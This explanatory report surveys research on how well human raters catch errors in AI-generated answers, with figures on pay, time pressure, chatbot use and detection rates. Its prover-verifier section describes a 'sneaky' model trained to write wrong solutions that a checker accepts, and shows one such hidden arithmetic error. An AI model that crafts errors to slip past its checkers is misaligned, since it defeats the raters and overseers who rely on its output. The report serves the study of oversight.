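Performance pay improves accuracy on some tasks. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues put 20 typos into a short article and asked Mechanical Turk workers to find them. Workers found more typos when they could earn a bonus for finding enough of them. The bonus had to be large enough to notice, but the exact number of typos required made little difference. Similar bonuses did not improve transcriptions of handwriting or audio. Ho and colleagues concluded that performance pay works when extra effort produces better work, and suggested checking beforehand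 whether people who spend longer on a task do it better.

By that test, a bonus should help raters look up a date but may not help them judge an unfamiliar proof. Proofreading is the closest of these tasks to error detection, but a subtle error usually isn't visible on the page the way a typo is. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reached a similar view in 1999 after reviewing 74 experiments on incentives. Most often, incentives didn't change average performance, and they argued that effort adds little when people lack the skill a task needs. Paying $180 an hour for ratings of medical answers may therefore improve them mostly by attracting doctors.

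Paying for accuracy also requires someone to know which answers are wrong. Suppose a developer knows the truth about one answer in ten, and raters can't tell which ones. Each rating then has a one-in-ten chance of being scored, so the bonus must be ten times as large to provide the same incentive. In the earlier example of a 90-second check, the break-even bonus would rise from about $9.40 to about $94.

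Rewarding agreement between raters is cheaper, because nobody needs to know the right answer. In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested 14 incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk workers who answered questions about a website's content. Most barely improved accuracy. The ones that helped combined money with a prompt to think about how other workers would answer. Such schemes suit features that most people can see if they look. They could backfire with subtle errors, because a rater who catches what the others missed would lose the bonus.

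### Raters who use chatbots

A rater short of time can also ask a chatbot to do the work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarize medical abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a program trained to recognize ChatGPT's prose that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. In a larger study later that year, Veselovsky and colleagues put the figure at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to copy and paste cut use by about half. The summaries from workers asked not to use AI contained less of the essential information.

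These figures describe the chatbots and habits of 2023. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) surveyed people on a platform that recruits research participants, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Others may have done so without admitting it. Detection has also become harder. In 2025 Sean Westwood built an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, so passing them is poor evidence that a person did the work.

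None of these studies measured ratings. A detector can examine the prose of a summary but not a click on "reply A", and the share of commercial ratings that chatbots produce is unknown. Raters do have an incentive to use chatbots, since pasting an answer into one is much quicker than looking up the answer's claims.

Using a chatbot may improve a rating when the prompt is outside the rater's expertise, and some developers deliberately supply AI help. When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors an AI-written critique, the contractors often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. A rater who works this way filters out some of the AI's false alarms but will tend to miss errors that the AI missed. This risk is greatest when the rater consults the model that wrote the answer, because it may repeat the same mistake when checking it.

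## What a time limit does to accuracy

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff and have studied it for over a century, mostly in decisions that take about a second. A rating takes longer, and a deadline reduces its accuracy in different ways depending on whether the rater goes by an impression or looks things up.

### Forming an impression

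The usual explanation of the tradeoff is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. It describes a person who chooses between two options by gathering evidence bit by bit. The evidence is noisy, so the running total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the correct option. The person decides when the total reaches a bound, which lies at +a for the correct option and −a for the wrong one. If v is the drift (the average evidence gained per unit of time) and the noise has size 1, then

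error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

Suppose v is 0.5. With bounds at ±1, the person errs 27% of the time and takes 0.92 units on average. Moving the bounds to ±2 cuts errors to 12% but lengthens the average decision to 3.05 units. At ±3, errors fall to 5% and decisions take 5.43 units. This last move adds slightly more time than the one before and prevents about half as many errors. A deadline forces the person to use closer bounds and decide on weaker evidence.

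A subtle error gives the rater little evidence, so v is small. Reducing the rater's error rate to 12% takes 76 units of time when v is 0.1, 25 times as long as when v is 0.5. If reading the answer gives no evidence, v is zero and the rater is guessing, however long the decision takes. A wrong answer that reads well can make v negative, because each rereading makes it seem more convincing. At v = −0.5, moving the bounds from ±1 to ±2 raises the error rate from 73% to 88%.

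Raters may also favor approval before they start reading. The table compares a neutral rater with one who starts half a unit closer to the "approve" bound. The evidence is equally strong (0.5) for right and wrong answers.

| Rater | Bounds | Wrong answers approved | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | ±2 | 12% | 12% |
| Neutral | ±1 (hurried) | 27% | 27% |
| Leans towards approval | ±2 | 21% | 6% |
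| Leans towards approval | ±1 (hurried) | 54% | 10% |

A time limit makes a neutral rater more likely to approve wrong answers and to reject right ones, by equal amounts. A rater who expects answers to be right mostly approves more wrong ones, because there is less time for the evidence to overcome that expectation.

The model works best for quick judgements made in one go, such as whether a word appeared on a list. It suits a rater's first impression of an answer but not checking a long one, because evidence about a long answer doesn't arrive at a steady rate. Knowing that nine claims are true reveals little about the tenth, while a single lookup can establish whether it is true. The model also leaves out the rater's choice of what to look at.

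### Looking up claims

A simpler model fits this kind of checking better. Suppose an answer makes n claims, exactly one of which is wrong, and the rater checks them in random order. As in the earlier rule for a single check, a lookup takes t minutes and exposes a wrong claim with probability h. If the rater has T minutes, then

chance of catching the error = h × T / (n × t)

until the rater has checked everything, after which the chance stays at h.

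If an answer makes 20 claims, one of them wrong, and each takes 90 seconds to look up, a rater with ten minutes can check fewer than seven, or about a third. If looking up the wrong claim reveals the error 90% of the time, the rater has about a 30% chance of catching it. With three minutes, the rater can check two claims and the chance is 9%. Reaching 90% takes half an hour. These figures leave out reading time. Reading a 500-word answer takes about two minutes, which lowers the chance for a rater with ten minutes to 24%.

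In this model, detection rises in proportion to time until the rater has checked every claim, so halving the time halves detection. The rater flags only errors that a lookup has exposed, so a shorter limit produces more misses but no extra false alarms.

Assuming that raters check in random order is pessimistic, since a rater who senses where the error is can check there first, though a subtle error gives few hints about its location.

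### People working quickly without AI

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people answer questions about a long text when they can only skim it. Wen and colleagues later used the QuALITY dataset for their reading task. Workers on Mechanical Turk first saw a question and four possible answers. They then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Each correct answer earned 20 cents. The average bonus was $1.03 for ten questions, so workers got about five in ten right, compared with the two or three expected from guessing.

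A person reading at normal speed can read about 160 words in 40 seconds, or about 4% of a typical passage. If workers who failed to find the answer guessed among the four options, they must have found it about 35% of the time. Searching for keywords evidently worked much better than reading at random. It worked less well on questions that required understanding more of the text, though the difference was small. Readers without a time limit said that 81% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, compared with 74% of the easy ones.

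These untimed readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage and its 20 questions. On a sample of 367 questions, the majority answer of three such readers was right 93.5% of the time. By contrast, on 49.9% of the questions in the dataset, most of the hurried workers answered incorrectly.

The time limit probably explains much, but not all, of this gap. Pang and colleagues paid the question writers a bonus for questions that hurried workers failed and careful readers answered correctly, so ordinary questions would probably show a smaller gap. The 93.5% also comes from pooling three people's answers, which is usually more accurate than relying on one person's.

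Rushing reduces accuracy less when the task is to recognize something familiar. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed workers a fast stream of items and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. The workers knew they would miss some. A program then combined several workers' key presses to estimate which items they were responding to. The table compares these results with those of three workers going at their own pace.

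| Task | Seconds per item | Targets found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting things in images | 1.7 → 0.1 | 96% → 81% | 97% → 97% |
| Finding positive tweets | 4.25 → 0.25 | 97% → 84% | 93% → 94% |
| Finding synonyms | 6.23 → 0.6 | 94% → 86% | 89% → 88% |
| Finding articles on a topic | 14.33 → 2 | 94% → 81% | 96% → 95% |

The hurried workers missed more targets, but their flags were about as reliable as before. That resembles the lookup model more than a neutral rater in the drift-diffusion model, though the program's threshold for accepting a key press also affects the balance between missed targets and false flags. Using ten workers per image instead of five brought the share of targets found back to 96%, and the method still took only a fifth of the usual working time.

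Adding raters works if different people miss different things. Some of the misses in this study had a common cause. In the image task, 72% of the images that workers overlooked were atypical examples of their category. Several hurried raters may likewise all miss the same unusual error.

Noticing that something was missing was much harder. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to press the key for images without a dog, they found only 31% at a tenth of a second per image, compared with 94% of the images with a dog. They needed half a second per image to reach 90%. A person can recognize a dog at a glance but has to check the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Many subtle errors are also omissions, like the missing safeguard in the "/safedir" code.

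### Radiologists reading at double speed

Time pressure affects medical experts too. In a 2015 pilot study, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues timed five radiologists to find their usual pace. Each then read 12 abdominal CT scans at that pace and a similar set of 12 at twice the speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 cases (10%) at normal speed to 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed.

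Sixty cases read by five people is a small sample, and one or two careless readers could account for much of the difference. In an interview titled *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to radiologists' normal work. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin criticize research on reading speed more broadly for drawing conclusions about all radiology practices from a few radiologists and a limited number of scans.

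In an earlier experiment, Edwards and colleagues had 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images, each batch at a different speed. False alarms fell under time pressure, but this may only mean that the radiologists had become more reluctant to flag anything. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time but said they could not have kept it up.

Records of ordinary hospital work show a much weaker link between speed and errors. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of bowel scans, found that radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal also detected slightly more polyps. Each 16% increase in reading time went with a 1% increase in detection. If that pattern held, doubling the time would raise detection by only about 5%. The slower radiologists' positive findings were not clearly more reliable.

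AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a smaller comparison, which found no significant difference in reading time between scans with reporting errors and other scans. CT scans with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes to read, and the others took 25.0. But radiologists ordinarily choose how long to spend on a scan, and they tend to spend longer on difficult ones, where errors are also more likely. This can hide the harm done by rushing. Reading fast may also harm accuracy less when it is a radiologist's natural pace than when a manager tells them to speed up.

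### Accepting an AI's answer under pressure

A rater usually sees the model's answer before forming a view. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested how time pressure affects people in that situation. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following rules that linked symptoms to treatments. Everything they needed was on the screen, so they could verify a recommendation by working through the rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

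In the main experiment, Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned 316 people to work on puzzles for 20 minutes, with or without timers. One timer counted down the session and another showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which participants could exceed. Participants earned full marks for choosing the best medicine and half marks for the second-best.

| Help from the AI | Average score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Bad recommendations accepted |
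|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Recommendation shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Recommendation shown after the person's own answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

"Bad" covers both wrong and second-best recommendations, so the last column is close to, but not exactly, the rate of wrong approvals. Some participants may also have reached the same bad answer by themselves.

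When people saw the recommendation first, the timer barely changed their average score, but the share of the AI's bad recommendations they accepted rose from 41% to 59%. The score presumably held up because they also accepted more of its good ones. The rise doesn't show in the average, but it is serious for anyone who relies on raters to find a model's errors.

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people treat the AI's recommendation as an anchor and, when short of time, stop before they have adjusted far enough from it. The rater in the drift-diffusion example who leaned towards approval did the same.

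If people answer before they see the AI's recommendation, they anchor on their own answer, and time pressure can have the opposite effect. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people with less time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, describes earlier research in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's. Whether the recommendation comes first or second, people in a hurry tend to stick with the answer that came first, which in ordinary rating work is the model's.

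People may also keep their hurried habits after the pressure ends. In Swaroop and colleagues' other experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When people saw the recommendation first, they accepted 51% of bad recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with a timer kept about the same pace and behaviour after it was removed. A developer who occasionally gives raters unlimited time on an item may therefore see little extra checking.

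Spending longer on a decision doesn't guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when the stakes were higher, but they also tended to accept incorrect AI advice more often. They may have spent the extra time looking for reasons to agree.

Researchers now treat the link between time pressure and reliance on AI as fairly well established. For *Offloading Score* (2026), 40 people built web applications with AI tools of their choice, half with one hour and half with four. The experiment tested a new measure of reliance, which should be higher for the group with less time if it is valid. Heavy reliance does not necessarily mean missed errors, however, because a programmer with one hour may rely on AI to write the code and still test it.

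### Maths solutions in 45 seconds

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a large rating experiment at OpenAI in which the time limit stayed the same and the model's training changed. The researchers took a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written maths and trained it on grade-school problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when its final answer was correct. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

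The researchers then had 75 contractors judge solutions from the original model and from two later points in training. They assigned solutions at random and gave each contractor equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. They used only problems for which the model had produced both kinds of solution, which excluded about a third of the problems. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid throughout, not just in its final answer. They could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. The researchers told them that they might not have time to read everything and should then guess from what they had read.

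Contractors were paid for completing the work and never learned whether their verdicts were right. None worked more than four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, Kirchner and colleagues had 15,983 judgements.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors could reliably tell whether the original model's solutions were correct. As the model was trained further for correctness, they became slower and less accurate, and the decline was steepest on problems the model often got wrong. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. Training a model only for correctness may therefore make raters worse at noticing its errors.

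Length alone could have caused part of this decline. At a normal reading speed, a rater can read about 180 words in 45 seconds, but the sample task in the paper, including the problem, is more than 200 words long. When solutions get longer and the time limit stays the same, raters have to judge more of them without reading to the end.

All contractors worked to the same limit, so the experiment shows what training did to their accuracy under pressure, but not how many of their errors the pressure caused. With five minutes, they might have judged the later solutions as well as the early ones, or the garbled reasoning might still have defeated them. Wen and colleagues also used fixed limits. The studies differ in whether they can attribute errors to time:

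| Study | Time allowed | Slower comparison | Can it attribute errors to time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds per question | Untimed reading | Partly, because writers aimed to defeat skimming |
| Krishna and colleagues | 0.1 to 2 seconds per item | Workers' own pace | Mostly, though instructions and number of workers also differed |
| Sokolovskaya and colleagues | Half the usual time | Usual pace | Yes, but with only five radiologists |
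| Swaroop and colleagues | Suggested 60 seconds per puzzle | No timers, assigned at random | Yes |
| *Computed tomographic colonography* | Radiologists' own pace | None set by researchers | No |
| AuntMinnieEurope | Radiologists' own pace | None set by researchers | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 45 seconds per solution | None | No |

### Training a model to be easier to check

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to make the solutions easier to judge. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained the larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" role was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated the same way. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and repeated the process for several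 rounds, so the sneaky prover had to find ways to mislead the verifier that it had not yet learned to recognize.

Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they found its solutions as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model had. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the method kept about half of the improvement in performance. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". They think they may have overestimated it, because they made the model use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it.

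The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked with verifiers trained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. Training was unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped getting better at resisting tricks. Kirchner and colleagues caution that other training settings might have changed these results.

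The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. Each gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. Every other step is valid, so a rater without a calculator would have to redo the division in their head to catch the mistake.

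According to the paper's abstract, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. This finding comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so by the later rounds they had more practice but may also have been more tired. Fatigue could have lowered their accuracy even if the mistakes had stayed equally obvious, while practice could have hidden part of a real decline. The main results, on training for correctness and on the helpful prover, come from the later experiment with 75 contractors and do not have this problem.

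One way to avoid the legibility tax may be to have one model solve the problem and another explain the solution, as Kirchner and colleagues suggested. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with much smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after a "translator" rewrote its solutions to be easier to check. A model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. The translated solutions generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds, which should help a rater with 45 seconds, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

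## How often raters catch factual errors

A factual error is a false claim about the world or a source, such as a wrong dose, an invented reference or a study placed in the wrong country. Raters can often check such claims by looking them up, but measured detection rates range from about one error in ten to four in five. The higher rates come from raters who had the right source in front of them.

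### Medical answers from chatbots

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 answers from GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. For 140 of these answers, the prompt was designed to make the model slip in a factual error.

Twenty people did the first reading: eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. They scored each answer as a whole, then marked false claims and misleading statements about certainty, risk or urgency in each section. Students and researchers had to find at least one source per answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. The students and professionals earned more than $18 an hour and worked flexible hours, so they did not lose money by checking.

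To find out which sections were wrong, Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 look for errors. They then sent 834 sections to adjudicators, nearly all because the first readers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. The recruitment site Prolific had verified that the medical adjudicators were general practitioners. They earned $130 an hour and judged each section from their own knowledge and the earlier comments. Separately, fact-checkers paid $30 an hour searched for evidence.

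First readers caught 21% of the sections that medical adjudicators judged wrong and 20% of those that fact-checkers judged wrong. AI researchers caught 35% to 37%, students 22% to 23%, and medical professionals 11% to 12%. The professionals may have done worst because they looked up less, though the groups were small and did not all read the same answers.

The first readers raised few false alarms, and the medical adjudicators agreed with 87% of their flags. The readers' guidelines told them to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate, which may have made them reluctant to flag. Some of the errors they missed were not trivial. On first reading a section, the medical adjudicators said 35% of the time that it contained an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

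Even fewer errors showed up in the ratings when raters scored an answer as a whole. Among short answers in which every section was wrong, the most common overall rating was "accurate".

The 20% figure could be too high or too low. Adjudicators did not see sections that all the first readers and GPT-5 had passed, except for 35 where everyone had missed a deliberately inserted error, so most errors that everyone missed don't count against the readers. But adjudicators also read comments alleging an error, and in 8% of judgements a medical adjudicator who had seen nothing wrong changed their mind after reading them. Adjudicators also counted some bad citations as errors, although the guidelines had told first readers not to verify citations. When two adjudicators reviewed the same section, they gave different verdicts 19% of the time if they were medical adjudicators and 33% of the time if they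 were fact-checkers.

### Confident answers

Crowdworkers judging more ordinary text did about as badly. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models from that year write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious, authoritative, simple or complex. Crowdworkers on Prolific saw two outputs at a time and marked each for seven types of error. They were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Hosking and his co-authors checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

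| Style of output | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Authors found a factual error | Most the crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column is the crowdworkers' figure divided by the authors'. This is the highest detection rate the crowdworkers could have had, and they reached it only if every output they flagged was wrong. It applies to the majority verdict of several workers, so individuals may have caught errors but been outvoted.

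Crowdworkers found fewer errors in authoritative outputs than in cautious ones, while the authors found more errors in the authoritative outputs. This is good evidence that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, but it doesn't establish how much harder. The authors checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

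In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other type. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals to answer, which are obvious from the text, unlike most factual errors.

To check that these crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with one that the same model had written for a different request. Workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. This required reading the responses but not looking anything up, so passing the check does little to show whether workers verified facts. Workers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a response and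 then find errors to match it.

Judging by their pay, workers did little checking. They earned £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a worker had to read the request, which might include a whole news article, read two responses and answer at least 14 questions about errors.

An answer's format, as well as its tone, may affect how well people notice errors. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024), Christine Anderl and colleagues had people rate the credibility of accurate and partly inaccurate information. Some got it from a chatbot, others from a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. People were better at noticing inaccuracies when the same information appeared as static text, whether or not it carried a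 familiar brand name. Because participants rated credibility rather than judging the information right or wrong, the experiments show a difference between formats but not a detection rate.

### Checking with a source or a search engine

Raters catch more errors when they have time and tools, and know that errors are common. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked 517 of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow against accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials, and found incorrect information in 52%.

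Twelve programmers, nearly all of them students, then spent 20 minutes each judging answers to up to eight of these questions. They could search the web and run code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. Each got through about five questions, with two answers per question, or about two minutes per answer. They overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so the 39% is probably based on fewer than 40 judgements of wrong answers. The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, and newer models may make different mistakes.

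Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, paid 162 people on Prolific $12 an hour to check tables of facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and used these for about 30% of the answers. Some raters could open and search the full article, some saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and some saw only an AI-written explanation of the answer.

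| What raters could consult | Seconds per correct verdict | Verdicts correct | Wrong answers approved | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's averages. If A is the share of correct verdicts, P the share of answers approved and 30% of the answers are wrong, then

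wrong-approval rate = (P − A + 0.3) / 0.6

Raters who had the full article approved about a quarter of the wrong answers, although some of the errors were blatant, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. These raters were checking more than people often do, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles where a rater had not opened the supporting material or had finished in under 30 seconds.

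With the three paragraphs, raters worked faster and approved fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones. They may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough information to confirm it. This seems to have happened mainly with lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article.

People also differ in how they use an AI's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people answered quizzes, summarized articles and planned trips using a chatbot whose answers included plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it most skipped the step of understanding the task, copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it least read the task carefully and looked for specific details. General warnings may do little to change this.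 In another experiment the paper describes, warning people about AI as a source lowered their trust in it but did not stop specific false claims from influencing their reasoning.

### When an AI explains or criticizes the answer

The AI explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment made raters much more likely to approve wrong answers, but the share of correct verdicts hardly changed because most answers were right and raters with an explanation almost never flagged a right one. Raters' ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, measured by d' in signal detection theory, was similar with the full article (about 2.0), the paragraphs (1.9) and the explanation (1.8). Their criterion, which measures how suspicious they had to be before flagging an answer, was much higher with the explanation (about 1.15) than with the full article (0.35) or the paragraphs (0.07).

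These figures are rough because they come from group averages. They also can't show whether the raters had become less demanding, because an explanation that makes every answer look better, right or wrong, would produce the same numbers.

The raters had some reason to trust the explanations, because Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The explanations actually came from the same model that had written the answers, which was prompted to justify them. Even so, it sometimes identified a wrong answer as wrong. The experiment therefore tests explanations biased towards approval, and an AI instructed to weigh the evidence might do less harm.

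Even an AI designed to give correct verdicts can mislead people when it is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers fact-checked claims. Some read passages from a search engine, and others read a language model's verdict and explanation. Those who read explanations worked faster than those who read passages and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people with search results.

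An AI that looks for faults can help raters find them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI experiment in which contractors were asked to criticize summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each summary covered one aspect of its passage. Some came from a model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a serious flaw. The people who hid a flaw also recorded it, and later judged whether the contractors had found it.

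OpenAI paid the contractors by the hour and set no time limit. It told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, but to take long enough to cover all the possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. Working alone, they found the hidden flaw in 27% of the misleading summaries. When they also saw eight criticisms written by a model, they found it in 45%. Both figures have a margin of about five percentage points either way. Some of the flaws were omissions, so these rates don't cover false statements alone.

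Since the contractors had no deadline, the 27% figure suggests that removing time pressure is not enough for people to find a well-hidden flaw. The figure may also reflect the instruction to read no more than necessary.

Contractors criticized 78% of the ordinary model-written summaries with the model's help and 54% without it. Nobody knew how many of these summaries were flawed, so neither figure is a detection rate, and the increase could have come from contractors accepting bad criticisms. The results for the misleading summaries make that explanation somewhat less likely. The people who wrote those summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when contractors had help and 73% when they didn't.

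Saunders et al. and Irons et al. used different tasks, raters and models, so several things could explain the gap between their results. One likely cause is that a criticism points raters to a particular fault, which they can check against the passage, while an explanation that supports the answer gives them a reason to stop checking.

### Rechecking labels that people had already given

Researchers can also estimate how many errors raters miss by rechecking old ratings. Jerry Wei and colleagues did this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). For an earlier project, freelancers had checked about 16,000 claims from AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues built an automated checker that looked up the same claims with Google, and it agreed with the freelancers on 72% of them. They then investigated 100 of the disagreements themselves, using the whole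 web. The checker was right in 76 cases and the freelancers in 19. Both were wrong in the other five, which was possible because a claim could also be labelled irrelevant.

Some of the freelancers' mistakes may have come from the rules they followed. A careful freelancer would have marked a true claim as unsupported if it was missing from Wikipedia. Other mistakes may have come from overlooking or misreading something in the article, which is closer to what a hurried rater does.

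The freelancers were right on 19% of a sample drawn entirely from the 28% of claims on which they and the checker disagreed, so that figure is not their accuracy on all claims. If those 100 cases were typical, the freelancers were wrong on 81% of the disagreements, or about 23% of all claims. Their overall error rate would be higher if they and the checker sometimes made the same mistake, but nobody examined the claims on which they agreed. The 23% also counts together false claims that the freelancers approved and true ones that they rejected.

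*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked DeFacto, a collection of summaries that people had already compared with their source texts. A language model suggested possible errors, and researchers decided which were real. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had called consistent with the source, 128 (26%) were not. Because this is a percentage of approved summaries rather than of errors, it can't be compared directly with a detection rate. The model's suggestions also raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so earlier annotation had caught at most 76% of the errors.

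Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. Their medical adjudicators reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had not, and confirmed an error in 51 (78%). The original annotators may not have been looking for some of these errors, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. But one error concerned how much bleeding is normal after the procedure, which could affect a patient's safety.

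Raters agree much more when they are given a verified answer. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for systems that detect false claims, two annotators judged answers from 17 models using a verified answer and supporting evidence. Their agreement ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that raters struggle more with finding the relevant fact than with recognizing a contradiction once they have it. Raters can still disagree when they have evidence, and Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers did so on a third of the sections that two of them reviewed. Medical advice often has no single verified answer to compare it with.

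Errors that raters miss can also make a good error detector look useless. When Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 using only the sections on which all the first readers agreed, just 2% of its flags counted as correct, because the readers had agreed that only six sections were wrong. When they scored it against the medical adjudicators' verdicts, 90% of its flags were correct. That figure favored GPT-5 because the adjudicators had reviewed the sections it flagged, but new runs without this advantage still scored about 82%.

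## How often raters catch errors in reasoning, proofs and research

Raters can't look up the errors in a new argument the way they can look up a date, so they have to follow the steps and sometimes redo them. Measured detection rates range from about 25% for scientists reviewing medical papers to about 90% for specialists judging one sentence at a time.

### One wrong step

Suppose a farmer called Umar has 70 square metres of bananas, with 31 bananas per square metre, and can harvest them every four months. How many can he harvest in a year? A language model's solution runs roughly as follows:

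1. Umar can harvest every four months, so he can harvest four times a year.
2. Each harvest gives 31 × 70 = 2,170 bananas.
3. In a year he can harvest 4 × 2,170 = 8,680 bananas.

Both multiplications are right, but a year contains three four-month periods, so the answer should be 6,510. The false step is easy to miss because it repeats a number from the question and contains no arithmetic to check. Three of the four people who judged this solution accepted it, according to *Human Study Analysis*, a page of results from an experiment on how people check a model's reasoning.

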